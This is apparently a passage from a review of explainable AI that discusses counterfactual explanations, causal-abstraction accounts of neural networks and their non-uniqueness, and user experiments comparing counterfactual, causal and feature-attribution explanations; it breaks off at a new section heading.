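The boundary between approval and refusal at the woman's bank is the line where debt equals one third of income. The explanation "If you had owed £10,000" gives her one point on that line. Two others are an income of £45,000 with her present debt and an income of £36,000 with a debt of £12,000. The line has infinitely many points, and each gives a true counterfactual explanation.

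Many rules can fit a single point. A bank that ignored income and refused everyone who owes more than £10,000 would have sent her the same sentence about her debt, but the two banks would decide differently on her colleague, who owes £15,000 and earns £50,000 a year. The sentence also doesn't guarantee that owing £5,000 would be acceptable, since a model can turn downwards again, as g does. People will assume that the model doesn't do this, usually correctly, but the explanation doesn't establish it.

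More points help a lot if the boundary is simple. Someone who knows that the boundary is a straight line can draw it through the points at £30,000 and £45,000 and so learn the whole rule. With ten inputs, ten suitably placed points determine a flat boundary. If the boundary can bend anywhere, no fixed number of points is enough to determine it.

A decision can have so many counterfactual explanations that their number becomes a burden. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used averages as the alternative values and found six counterfactual explanations for one refused loan in the Lending Club data and 15 for another. The two lists shared only one explanation, that the loan was too large, even though SHAP had picked out the same features as most important for both loans. The lists also depended on the alternative values. When the researchers instead replaced each feature with the value typical of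 similar applicants who had been approved, the 15 explanations shrank to one, a low income. Loan size was no longer a reason, because those applicants had asked for about as much.

Critics call this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and consider it a weakness of counterfactuals. Shapley values, by contrast, are unique once the baseline is fixed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a unique number is no advantage if it doesn't explain the decision, and that a program can rank the counterfactuals and show only the most useful. That is fair, but whoever sets the ranking decides which of 15 true reasons an applicant is given.

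They also point out that SHAP's answer is unique only in theory. With many features, the program cannot try every order of adding them, so it estimates the values from a sample. In one test, a model used people's Facebook likes to choose whom to show an advertisement for the over-50s, and it chose a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. Five runs of SHAP gave varying lists of the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney appeared on all of them. The lists became consistent when the researchers took eight times as many samples. The counterfactual program took a tenth of a second to find five explanations, each naming a single page whose removal would have reversed the decision, among them Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley and Neil Young. But this was an easy case, because the model put the probability that the user was over 50 at 42%, just above the cutoff of 41.1%, so removing almost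 any of the evidence could reverse the decision.

### Causal accounts of the inside of a network

The explanations so far relate a model's inputs to its output without looking inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the parts of a neural network compute. If they could find the debt-to-income ratio inside the bank's network and show that the network uses it to make the decision, they would have the rule instead of scattered facts about its results.

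To make such a claim precise, researchers use causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model (the network) and a simpler one (an algorithm that people can follow). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. It needs a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

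τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network and H the algorithm. In words: intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

One of their examples is a small network with four inputs. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and reports whether those two answers agree. In the network, one unit computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. The two units are equal only when the inputs match, so together they represent the algorithm's check on the first two inputs, though neither does so alone.

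Researchers test an account by swapping parts between runs. Suppose they think certain units in the bank's network hold the debt-to-income ratio. They run the network on the woman's application, where the ratio is 50%, and on her colleague's, where it is 30%. Then they copy the activity of those units from the colleague's run into the woman's and let the network finish. If they are right, the network approves her. They repeat this with many pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 100% looks like strong evidence because it comes from interventions rather than correlations.

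Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass a given test. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. This can be computed from simpler steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either.

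The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logical steps that fit the activity, and found about 536 on average. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. The two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network with a handful of units, and most of them contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where in the network they happen.

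As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. These were all toy networks, and the circuit test is lenient, since a part that can do the job alone may not be the part that normally does it. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would.

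Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found one reason why accounts can pass too easily. A network rarely keeps a concept in one unit, so researchers train a translation that gathers the concept from many units into one place, swap it there and translate back. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated this translation may be. They proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to host the algorithm's steps. The first condition holds for text and digital images, and the others are at least roughly realistic.

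In experiments that went further than the theorem, they gave language models sentences in which two people find a mango and one gives it to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the recipient accordingly. With a powerful enough translation, the algorithm matched untrained models with 100% accuracy. Those models can't do the task, so the translation must have done the computation that was attributed to the network.

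### What might restore a single answer

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate and stretch the network's internal space but not fold it. In the mango experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked how well the model did the task. A good test should behave this way, but the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must either defend that assumption for the concept they are studying or trade the translation's accuracy against its complexity without a principled rule.

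Even linear translations can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model in which one internal direction records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear translation can tie the two together. Swapping "woman" in for "man" then pushes the verb from "is" to "are", as though the model made verbs agree with gender, which no competent model of English does. The researchers produced this effect in a real language model. They also examined a more plausible candidate, the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, in a model that adds correctly 99.1% of the time. They found a two-dimensional part of its internal space that passed the swapping test. Yet when they deleted that part, the model still got 98.8% right, so it had hardly needed it. (Networks can sometimes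 make up for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

Deletion is thus a useful second check, because removing a part that carries out a step should impair the network's performance. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend that an explanation justify whatever it leaves out. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not narrow the explanations to one, and a difference of one unit is a poor reason to reject a rival. Training a network on several tasks at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

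A translation can also be tested on cases it wasn't fitted to. In the 2025 mango experiments, the powerful translations failed when they were fitted on one set of names and tested on another. Geiger and colleagues likewise suggest that generalisation and prediction should guide which translations to admit.

Some researchers look for assumptions that mathematically guarantee an answer. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) assumes that many low-level variables act through a small number of shared factors, as genes with similar functions might. Under that assumption, an existing search algorithm recovers a causal model of the factors that is an abstraction of the system. This result does not establish whether a given network meets the assumption.

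Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study concepts that occupy a block of several internal coordinates. They proved that rewriting the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, and rearranging where they sit, preserves every causal account built on whole blocks. Any other rewriting breaks at least one such account. For instance, suppose we replace the first of two yes/no variables with a record of whether the two differ. Setting the original first variable to "no" now means copying the second variable into the new one, rather than fixing one variable at a chosen value. Two accounts that differ only inside a block therefore do not conflict, and researchers should expect a unique answer only for whole blocks, at most.

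Whether someone needs a unique explanation depends on what they will use it for. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An applicant who wants to know what the bank would do if her debt were smaller can use either of two explanations of its network, as long as both predict the same decision for every application. An engineer who plans to change the part that supposedly holds the ratio needs the explanation that is true of this network, because the wrong one could lead her to change units that the decision doesn't depend on.

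## Experiments that keep the information the same and change the form

The dual-possibility account predicts that counterfactuals will help people more than causal statements about the same feature. To test this, researchers can show two groups the same cases and decisions and vary only the wording of the explanations. Teams in Dublin have run most such experiments, and Byrne worked on nearly all of them.

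### A drink-driving app

In a 2022 experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to try SafeLimit, a simulated drink-driving app. It uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person spent drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty. The app made its decisions using the Widmark equation, a common way to estimate blood alcohol, rather than machine learning, with the limit set at 0.08%.

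Participants first judged whether the person in each of 40 cases was over or under the limit, or said they didn't know, and then saw the app's decision. For 41 participants, the decision came with a counterfactual (John would have been under the limit on 3 units instead of 4). Another 43 read a causal statement (John is over the limit because he drank 4 units), and the remaining 43 read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions on 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations. Half the people in the cases were over the limit, so guessing would get about 50% right.

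The accuracy figures below cover all 80 cases. Each rating is the total score on one of two eight-question questionnaires and could range from 8 to 40.

| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal statement | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Out of 80 cases, the groups got about 51, 49 and 47 right. Only the difference between the counterfactual and outcome-only groups was statistically reliable, although a trend test supported the order in the table, with causal statements in the middle. The two-point gap between counterfactuals and causal statements is about a quarter of the typical spread between people's scores, and detecting a gap that small would usually take more than 200 people in each group. The experiment shows that any difference between the two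 forms is probably small, but it doesn't establish that they are equally good.

The counterfactual group's lead was no larger in the second 40 cases than in the first 40. If the explanations were teaching people how the app worked, the lead would be expected to grow, because participants judged each training case before reading its explanation and had read none when they started. Warren and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals helped in both phases but produced no learning from one to the next. With differences this small, though, they could easily have missed a growing lead.

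The counterfactual group also had an extra figure, such as the 3 units in John's case, for every feature except gender and stomach fullness. If the extra figures caused the counterfactual group's lead, the lead should have been largest for units, weight and duration. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the explanations varied between features. But their experiment could barely detect the lead at all, so it was unlikely to show which features produced it.

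### Features with two values

The type of feature made more difference than the type of explanation. Each test question highlighted one feature, for example with the phrase "given this person's weight". In the second 40 cases, people did better on questions about gender and stomach fullness than on questions about weight and duration. Gender and stomach fullness were also the only features on which they improved between the two phases. The improvement didn't depend on which explanation people had read, so it probably came from practice.

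Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values people have to keep track of is what matters. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each, while weight had 36 in the materials and duration had 60. They suggest that a borrower may find it easier to follow advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. None of the hundred or more programs for generating counterfactuals prioritized such features at the time. However, a borrower told to reach "good" doesn't learn where the lender's limit lies.

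Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two experiments, with 136 and 211 people. Warren concludes from all three experiments that counterfactuals improve understanding, do slightly better than causal statements, and get higher ratings. People again found explanations easier to understand when the explanations referred to categorical features, which have a few distinct values. Warren then designed a program whose counterfactuals always refer to such features. Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) published an extended journal version of the research as *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*.

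### Higher ratings without better predictions

In the 2022 experiment, the two explanations differed much more clearly in people's ratings than in their predictions. People who read counterfactuals rated their satisfaction 5 points higher, out of a possible 32, than people who read causal statements, and their trust in the app 6 points higher. Both differences were reliable, and each was at least three-quarters of the typical spread between people.

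Causal statements even scored below the bare outcome, though these gaps could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues suggest that "because he drank 4 units" gives people no new information, since they can already see the 4 units on the screen. If so, the low ratings were reasonable. The researchers worry more about the opposite case, in which an explanation makes people trust a system without helping them understand it.

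### The same test without the figures

Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the explanations more closely by leaving out the numbers. One group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the other read that she was under the limit because she drank few units. The match is still imperfect, because "more" is relative to the amount Zoe actually drank and "few" is relative to some general standard. Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decisions, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then went on to 16 new cases.

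About half of the participants had a different app, ChemSafe, which decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. Celar and Byrne made it by relabelling SafeLimit. Body weight in kilograms became an exposure limit in parts per million, units of alcohol became pH, and an empty or full stomach became one of two technical ratings. The numbers and the underlying rule stayed the same, so the apps differed only in whether people already knew something about the subject.

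In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, as much for unfamiliar chemicals as for alcohol. But their predictions were equally accurate with either explanation. They got 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals. The chemicals score is about nine out of 16, compared with the eight expected from guessing.

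Celar and Byrne had no group without explanations, because Warren and colleagues' results had already suggested that both forms were better than the outcome alone. The equal scores therefore don't show whether either form helped. Celar and Byrne also chose hard cases, people whose estimated blood alcohol was between 0.06% and 0.09%, close to the limit of 0.08%. General knowledge is least useful for such cases, so they are a sensible test of what an explanation adds. But the words "more" and "few" can only teach people the direction in which a feature matters, and most people already know that drinking more puts you over the limit. They needed to know where the limit lay, and the researchers had removed the figures that might have helped them learn it. Removing the figures made the information in the two explanations match more closely, but it also left people with less to learn from either.

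### An app that gets everything backwards

Another experiment gives some idea of how much people were learning about the app at all. Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking fewer units would put someone over the limit. They acknowledge that nobody would sell such an app. A new group of 184 people saw 16 of the reversed decisions and then predicted 16 more.

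Participants' predictions matched the app's decisions only 42% of the time for alcohol, compared with 52% for chemicals. The other 58% of their alcohol predictions matched the correct formula, which the app consistently contradicted. Celar and Byrne conclude that people relied on what they knew about alcohol instead of what they had just seen the app do. People were still more confident about alcohol than about chemicals. The form of the explanation affected neither their accuracy nor how helpful they found the explanation.

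This makes the 66% from the first experiment weaker evidence that people understood the explanations. If people mostly predict what a sensible app would do, they will do fairly well whenever the app is sensible, even if they haven't understood the explanations. Chemicals are therefore the better test, and people scored only slightly above chance on them even when the app followed its normal rule.

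### When people decide for themselves

Celar and Byrne wondered whether counterfactuals might be more useful for people's own decisions, since people often plan what to do next time by thinking about what they could have done differently. They ran an experiment with 173 people, in which the first part was the same as before. In the second part, participants imagined that the figures described their own situation and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the app's decision. The researchers excluded 49 other people who strongly objected to ever driving after a drink or handling unfamiliar chemicals, because they might have refused every time.

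This time, people who had read counterfactuals were more accurate. The difference was reliable but small, and the form of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. The difference also varied by case. Accuracy was more than five percentage points higher with counterfactuals on eight of the 16 cases, and with causal statements on six.

Much of the unevenness came from a difference between safe and unsafe cases. When the app's unseen decision was "under the limit" or "safe", the counterfactual group did about 15 points better. When it was "over the limit" or "not safe", the causal group did about 8 points better. Celar and Byrne suggest that people pay more attention to explanations that mention a bad outcome. Counterfactuals mention one when the real outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if…"), and causal statements mention one when the real outcome was bad.

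A simpler explanation may be that the counterfactuals made people more willing to drive. They would then be right more often about safe cases and wrong more often about unsafe ones, which is the pattern Celar and Byrne found. This can't easily explain the whole result, because the gain on safe cases was larger than the loss on unsafe ones, but it could explain much of it. The two kinds of mistake also aren't equally serious. People who had read counterfactuals were more willing to drive when they would have been over the limit, so their higher average score doesn't necessarily mean they made better decisions.

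Celar and Byrne repeated the experiment with the reversed app and 186 people, and the form of explanation again made no reliable difference. Celar's doctoral thesis, *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (2023), reports four experiments of the same design with 731 people and draws the same conclusions. It appears to cover largely the same data, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Some experiments on a different problem support the idea that counterfactuals affect people's willingness to act. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025), a thesis with 13 experiments and 2,756 participants, includes five on whether people would abandon their own choice for an AI's. In the set-up Byrne describes, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone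 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. Only a fifth to a quarter of them switched when told that an AI system recommended the gamble, compared with about half when a human expert recommended it.

When participants were also given a counterfactual, that the outcome in earlier cases would have been worse under their choice, between a third and nearly half switched. The matching causal statement, that earlier outcomes were good because of the AI's choice, didn't seem to have this effect. This difference between counterfactual and causal statements is clearer than any in the prediction experiments. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who switches hasn't corrected a mistake or necessarily understood the AI better.

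### Other questions and more control

People may need to use an explanation to infer the causes of a decision, as well as to predict a decision from its causes. For example, someone who knows that a bank refused an applicant on £40,000 a year might try to infer whether the applicant's debt was high. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (Dai, Keane and colleagues, 2022) compared the two tasks in experiments with 243 people. The first used a simulated app for predicting grass growth on dairy farms, and the second set a similar problem on an alien planet. People were more accurate when they inferred causes from outcomes than when they predicted outcomes from causes.

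Dai and colleagues also gave some people counterfactuals about how the past could have been different and others "prefactuals" about how the future could be ("if you owe £10,000 next time, we will approve your loan"). Both forms helped equally with both tasks, and Dai reports that people found them equally satisfying. This fits the dual-possibility account but is only a weak test of it, because a prefactual also presents an alternative. In practice, a lender can word its advice either way.

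Giving people control over their explanations might also help, but people who can adjust an explanation usually see more of the model's behaviour too, so a better score may only reflect the extra information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate the effect of control from that of extra information in a laboratory experiment with 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe. Unlike the Dublin apps, their system was a trained machine-learning model, a random forest. Its inputs were labelled only A to E, so nobody could use what they knew about alcohol. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

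The students had half an hour to explore ten cases. Each click produced ten counterfactuals for the case they had chosen, and they could click as often as they liked. One group got counterfactuals from fixed settings. A second group could use sliders to make a feature more or less likely to change, or to leave it out. For a third group, the program set the sliders at random. The students then said which inputs affected the outcome, predicted the outcome for three new cases, and picked the change most likely to reverse the outcome in two more.

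Kölmel and colleagues expected the random settings to work best, because they would give people variety without the effort of choosing. People with random settings spent the longest on each case, and those with their own sliders left out features more often, but the groups' test scores and satisfaction didn't differ reliably. People with fixed settings were the most likely to think they understood the algorithm, while people with sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration.

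With only about 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. The groups also may not have had exactly the same information, since students with fixed settings couldn't ask for counterfactuals that left a particular input unchanged. By contrast, in a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), which Kölmel and colleagues cite, people understood the system better when they explored several counterfactuals instead of one. Giving people more facts about where a model's decisions change seems a more promising way to improve understanding than giving them more control over how they get those facts.

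### Byrne's verdict

Byrne's 2026 review concludes that counterfactual explanations help people predict an AI system's decisions better than no explanation does, but that causal explanations help just as much. People's higher ratings for counterfactuals therefore don't reflect a better understanding of what the system will do. Byrne's account of how people think had given her team reason to expect counterfactuals to help more, and Warren and colleagues had explicitly predicted that they would. Warren and colleagues also cite independent support from a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which found that several kinds of explanation improved people's performance and that "what if" explanations were not appreciably better than the rest.

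The Dublin experiments give no good reason to think that "if" is much better than "because" for helping people predict a model. They are less convincing evidence for the other part of this verdict, that "because" helps, since Warren and colleagues' causal group didn't do reliably better than people who had no explanation, and Celar and Byrne had no such group. None of these experiments included feature attributions, so they don't show whether a bar chart would have done better or worse than the two kinds of sentence.

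## Experiments on predicting the model: counterfactuals against feature attributions

To test whether counterfactuals teach people more about a model than feature attributions do, researchers have to show each kind of explanation to a different group, then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions. Very few have done this. The two closest experiments, from 2020 and 2026, found no advantage for counterfactuals, but neither was precise enough to rule out a modest one.

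### Five kinds of explanation and two tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers tested forward simulation and counterfactual simulation separately. In the forward test, people predicted the model's answers to new cases from memory. In the counterfactual test, people predicted its answers to altered versions of cases, first without explanations and then with explanations of the original cases in front of them. The model gave half of the altered cases the same answer as the originals, so always guessing "no change" would score 50%.

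The students tried five methods. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer, such as "if the review contains 'bittersweet', the answer is positive". Prototype used its own model, which classifies each case by its most similar stored example, and showed the students that example. Decision Boundary resembles a counterfactual explanation. It makes altered copies of a case and picks the one that gets the other answer with the fewest changes. It then shows the changes one at a time, along with how strongly the model favors an answer after each. Composite combined the other four methods.

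The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had explanations. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Personal records | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
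| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these 20 changes, only LIME's gain on personal records and Prototype's gain in counterfactual simulation are statistically reliable. Even if no explanation helped, about one of the 20 would look reliable by chance.

Decision Boundary showed no reliable gain anywhere, even in counterfactual simulation, where one might expect it to do best. But only about four people tried each method on each kind of data, so the estimates are rough. On personal records, the margin of error is about ±9 points for LIME and ±10 for Decision Boundary, so the 6-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides some evidence that LIME helps with tabular data, but very little evidence that it helps more than a counterfactual.

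One film review shows why a counterfactual can fail. The model had judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film to be positive. People had to predict its answer after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". Decision Boundary showed them a different negative version, in which the film was "sappy" and two other words had changed. Knowing that one set of changes reverses the answer doesn't reveal whether another set will. LIME did no better. The answer did change, but LIME gave all five of its words weights too small to suggest that it would. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 people predicted the answer correctly after reading an explanation.

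### Which way the output will move

Some questions about a model can be answered with one kind of attribution but not another. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked 80 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose. The participants were in four groups of 20. One group had no explanation, and the others had LIME, SHAP or a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Everyone practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

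People given LIME explanations predicted the model correctly 69% of the time, compared with 41% for SHAP, 46% for the additive model and 49% for no explanation. Only LIME's lead was reliable. These results fit the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers SHAP but not LIME.

Chen and colleagues also trained computer programs to answer the same questions from the same explanations. A program got 93% right with LIME after four practice examples, but reached only 65% with SHAP after 1,000. So people did badly with SHAP at least partly because the explanation contained little of the information they needed. People with LIME had nearly all of that information and still missed almost a third of the questions. Evidently, only some of them had learned to use the weights.

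The researchers applied the same method to Hase and Bansal's forward test. Like the students, the programs did best with LIME, then Anchor, then no explanation. However, the programs saw an explanation of the case they were predicting, which the students did not. Some of LIME's lead may therefore come from its scores revealing the model's prediction.

None of the 80 people saw a counterfactual. A counterfactual that changed only the feature in question would have given them the answer directly, at least for a change of that size.

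### House prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) report the fullest comparison so far in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. Early in 2025, they asked 236 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI, a random forest that used ten features, including the area, the size of the house and garden, and the year of construction.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

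- The control group saw the AI's prediction with no explanation.
- The feature-importance group also saw SHAP scores.
- The point-counterfactual group saw how the house would have had to differ for the AI to predict €50,000 less.
- The interval-counterfactual group saw ranges of values that would have had the same effect.

For the woman who earns £30,000 and cannot get a loan, a point counterfactual is "if you had owed £10,000, you would have got the loan". An interval counterfactual might be "if you had owed between £7,000 and £10,000". She learns more from the interval, because it rules out a model that would approve her loan if she owed £10,000 but refuse it if she owed £8,000.

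All participants completed three rounds. In the first, they saw 20 houses with the AI's predictions and any explanations, and estimated the true prices. In the second, they saw 20 more houses without predictions or explanations, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. They got the answers and explanations afterwards. In the third, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses. The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these houses.

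In the first round, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than the control group. The other two groups' errors were not reliably smaller. In the second round, no group was better than any other at estimating the true price or the AI's prediction. In the third, the interval group chose the AI more often than the control group did, but only when no features were hidden. Men made larger errors than women on average and chose the AI less often, which the researchers could not explain.

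Only the second round tests whether people could predict the AI. In the first round, they saw its prediction and estimated the price. They could do well by staying close to the AI's figure, since people usually made larger errors when they relied on themselves. The interval group may simply have stayed closer to it. That group's greater readiness to choose the AI in the third round is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

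The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types in both understanding and trust. But the body of the paper reports no statistically significant difference between explanation types. The claim seems to rest on the fact that only intervals did significantly better than the control group, which doesn't show that they did better than the other explanations. Compared with the control group, first-round errors fell by 0.16 standard deviations with intervals, 0.12 with point counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP (on a transformed scale). The 0.04 difference between intervals and point counterfactuals is a third of the improvement with point counterfactuals, which could itself be due to chance.

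The abstract also wrongly describes the design as within-subjects, which means that each person tries every kind of explanation. Each person had only one kind, so the study compared different people, and such comparisons are less sensitive because people differ so much.

The groups also did not all get the same information. The researchers barred the counterfactual programs from changing a house's location, energy efficiency or monument status, so those explanations could not show what a better location was worth. The SHAP explanations included a score for location, but the SHAP group did not predict the AI better in the second round, which suggests that the extra information was not a large advantage.

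Röber and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which point counterfactuals improved people's measured performance and three that did not confirm this improvement. Both groups include Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, which found small and mixed effects.

### Adding up the bars

Two of these experiments gave people attributions but didn't show how people used them. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 20 students think aloud as they tried to predict which of two answers a model would give. The students saw two kinds of display. The attribution display had coloured bars, one colour for each answer. The importance display showed only how strongly features had supported the model's answer, not which answer that was.

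Every student with the attribution display added up the bars for each side, often looking only at the longest ones, and chose the side with the larger total. The importance display didn't show which answer each feature supported, so students had to work that out themselves. Some remembered whether a high value of a feature had gone with one answer or the other. Some looked at the most important features and tried to recall a similar case. A few found patterns in the bars alone and ignored the features' values. This is a mistake because the same importance can go with either answer.

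The researchers then tested 335 people online, using models that classified wines by quality, patches of forest by type and people by income. Each model used five features. After ten practice cases, participants predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the explanation in view and 18 without it, then repeated the whole process. The table shows how often they were right.

| What people saw | Wine | Forest | Income |
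|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions in practice and in the test | 84% | 95% | 86% |
| Importance scores in practice and in the test | 65% | 62% | 80% |
| Attributions in practice only | 67% | 57% | 80% |
| Importance scores in practice only | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| No explanations | 61% | 58% | 68% |

In the forest experiment, people were nearly always right when they could see the bars. Without the bars, people who had practised with them did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. They had only learned to read the answer off the chart. Hase and Bansal had pointed out this weakness in the original version of forward simulation.

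The paper reports that practice with explanations generally helped people after the explanations were removed, and the averages for wine and income point that way. But in the detailed tests in its appendix, only the group that had practised with importance scores for wine was reliably better than people who had no explanations.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built simple models of each way of reasoning and found which one best matched each person's answers. When the attribution bars disappeared, between 32% and 65% of people, depending on the data, still seemed to be adding up scores from memory. The rest had gone back to watching a few features that looked important, as people without explanations did. These people had already passed a check that they understood the display, and the researchers had excluded another 165 who failed it.

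They didn't test counterfactuals, but suggest people might treat one as an extra example to remember. If so, a counterfactual would help most with new cases that resemble it.

In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same team tested 340 people. Some saw one set of weights for the whole model, some saw a decision tree of if-then rules, and some saw both. Like a counterfactual, a rule shows a value at which the decision changes. The weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the rules helped most with a less linear model that classified mushrooms. People found it harder to reverse the model's decision by changing one feature than to predict the decision. Reversing it requires reasoning backwards from the desired answer to an input that would produce it.

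An attribution can be designed to help with this backwards reasoning. *LEMON* (2021) introduced a method for explaining programs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Fifty people saw its explanations, another 50 saw LIME's, and all tried to edit the records to change the program's decision. The success rate was higher with the new method than with LIME, by an average of 9 percentage points when the program had found a match and 34 when it hadn't. The larger figure is about three times the biggest gap between any two of Hase and Bansal's methods, so the choice of attribution can matter a great deal.

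### When the attribution is partly wrong

LIME and SHAP only approximate what a complicated model does, and people may learn little from attributions because the attributions are inaccurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and an imaginary AI, so that the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

People saw jagged curves, and the AI assigned each curve to class A if it contained a particular peak and class B if it contained a particular valley. Each curve had many other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't tell by eye which one mattered. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlight exactly covered the relevant peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the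 highlighted area was correct. People practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Half of the curves were in each class.

Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The last two groups did reliably worse than the group with correct heatmaps and barely better than guessing. Baer and colleagues could not tell whether the small error at the 85% level lowered accuracy. They estimated a loss of 6.6 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

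Individual scores were sharply split. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the rest were close to chance. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 75%. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what they were looking for. More accurate explanations allowed some people to discover the rule, but many never did, even when the explanation was perfect.

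Some people may have predicted the AI's decisions without being able to say how it worked. When asked what pattern the AI had used, 9 of the 23 high scorers named the wrong one, and 2 said they had found none or described only the heatmap. They may have had the right idea but struggled to put it into words, or they may have learned what to do with the heatmap without forming a correct mental model of the AI.

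Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the worst heatmaps failed to help or drew people away from the right part of the curve. It does show that a more faithful attribution can improve understanding, though faithfulness alone is not enough.

### Changing one thing in a picture

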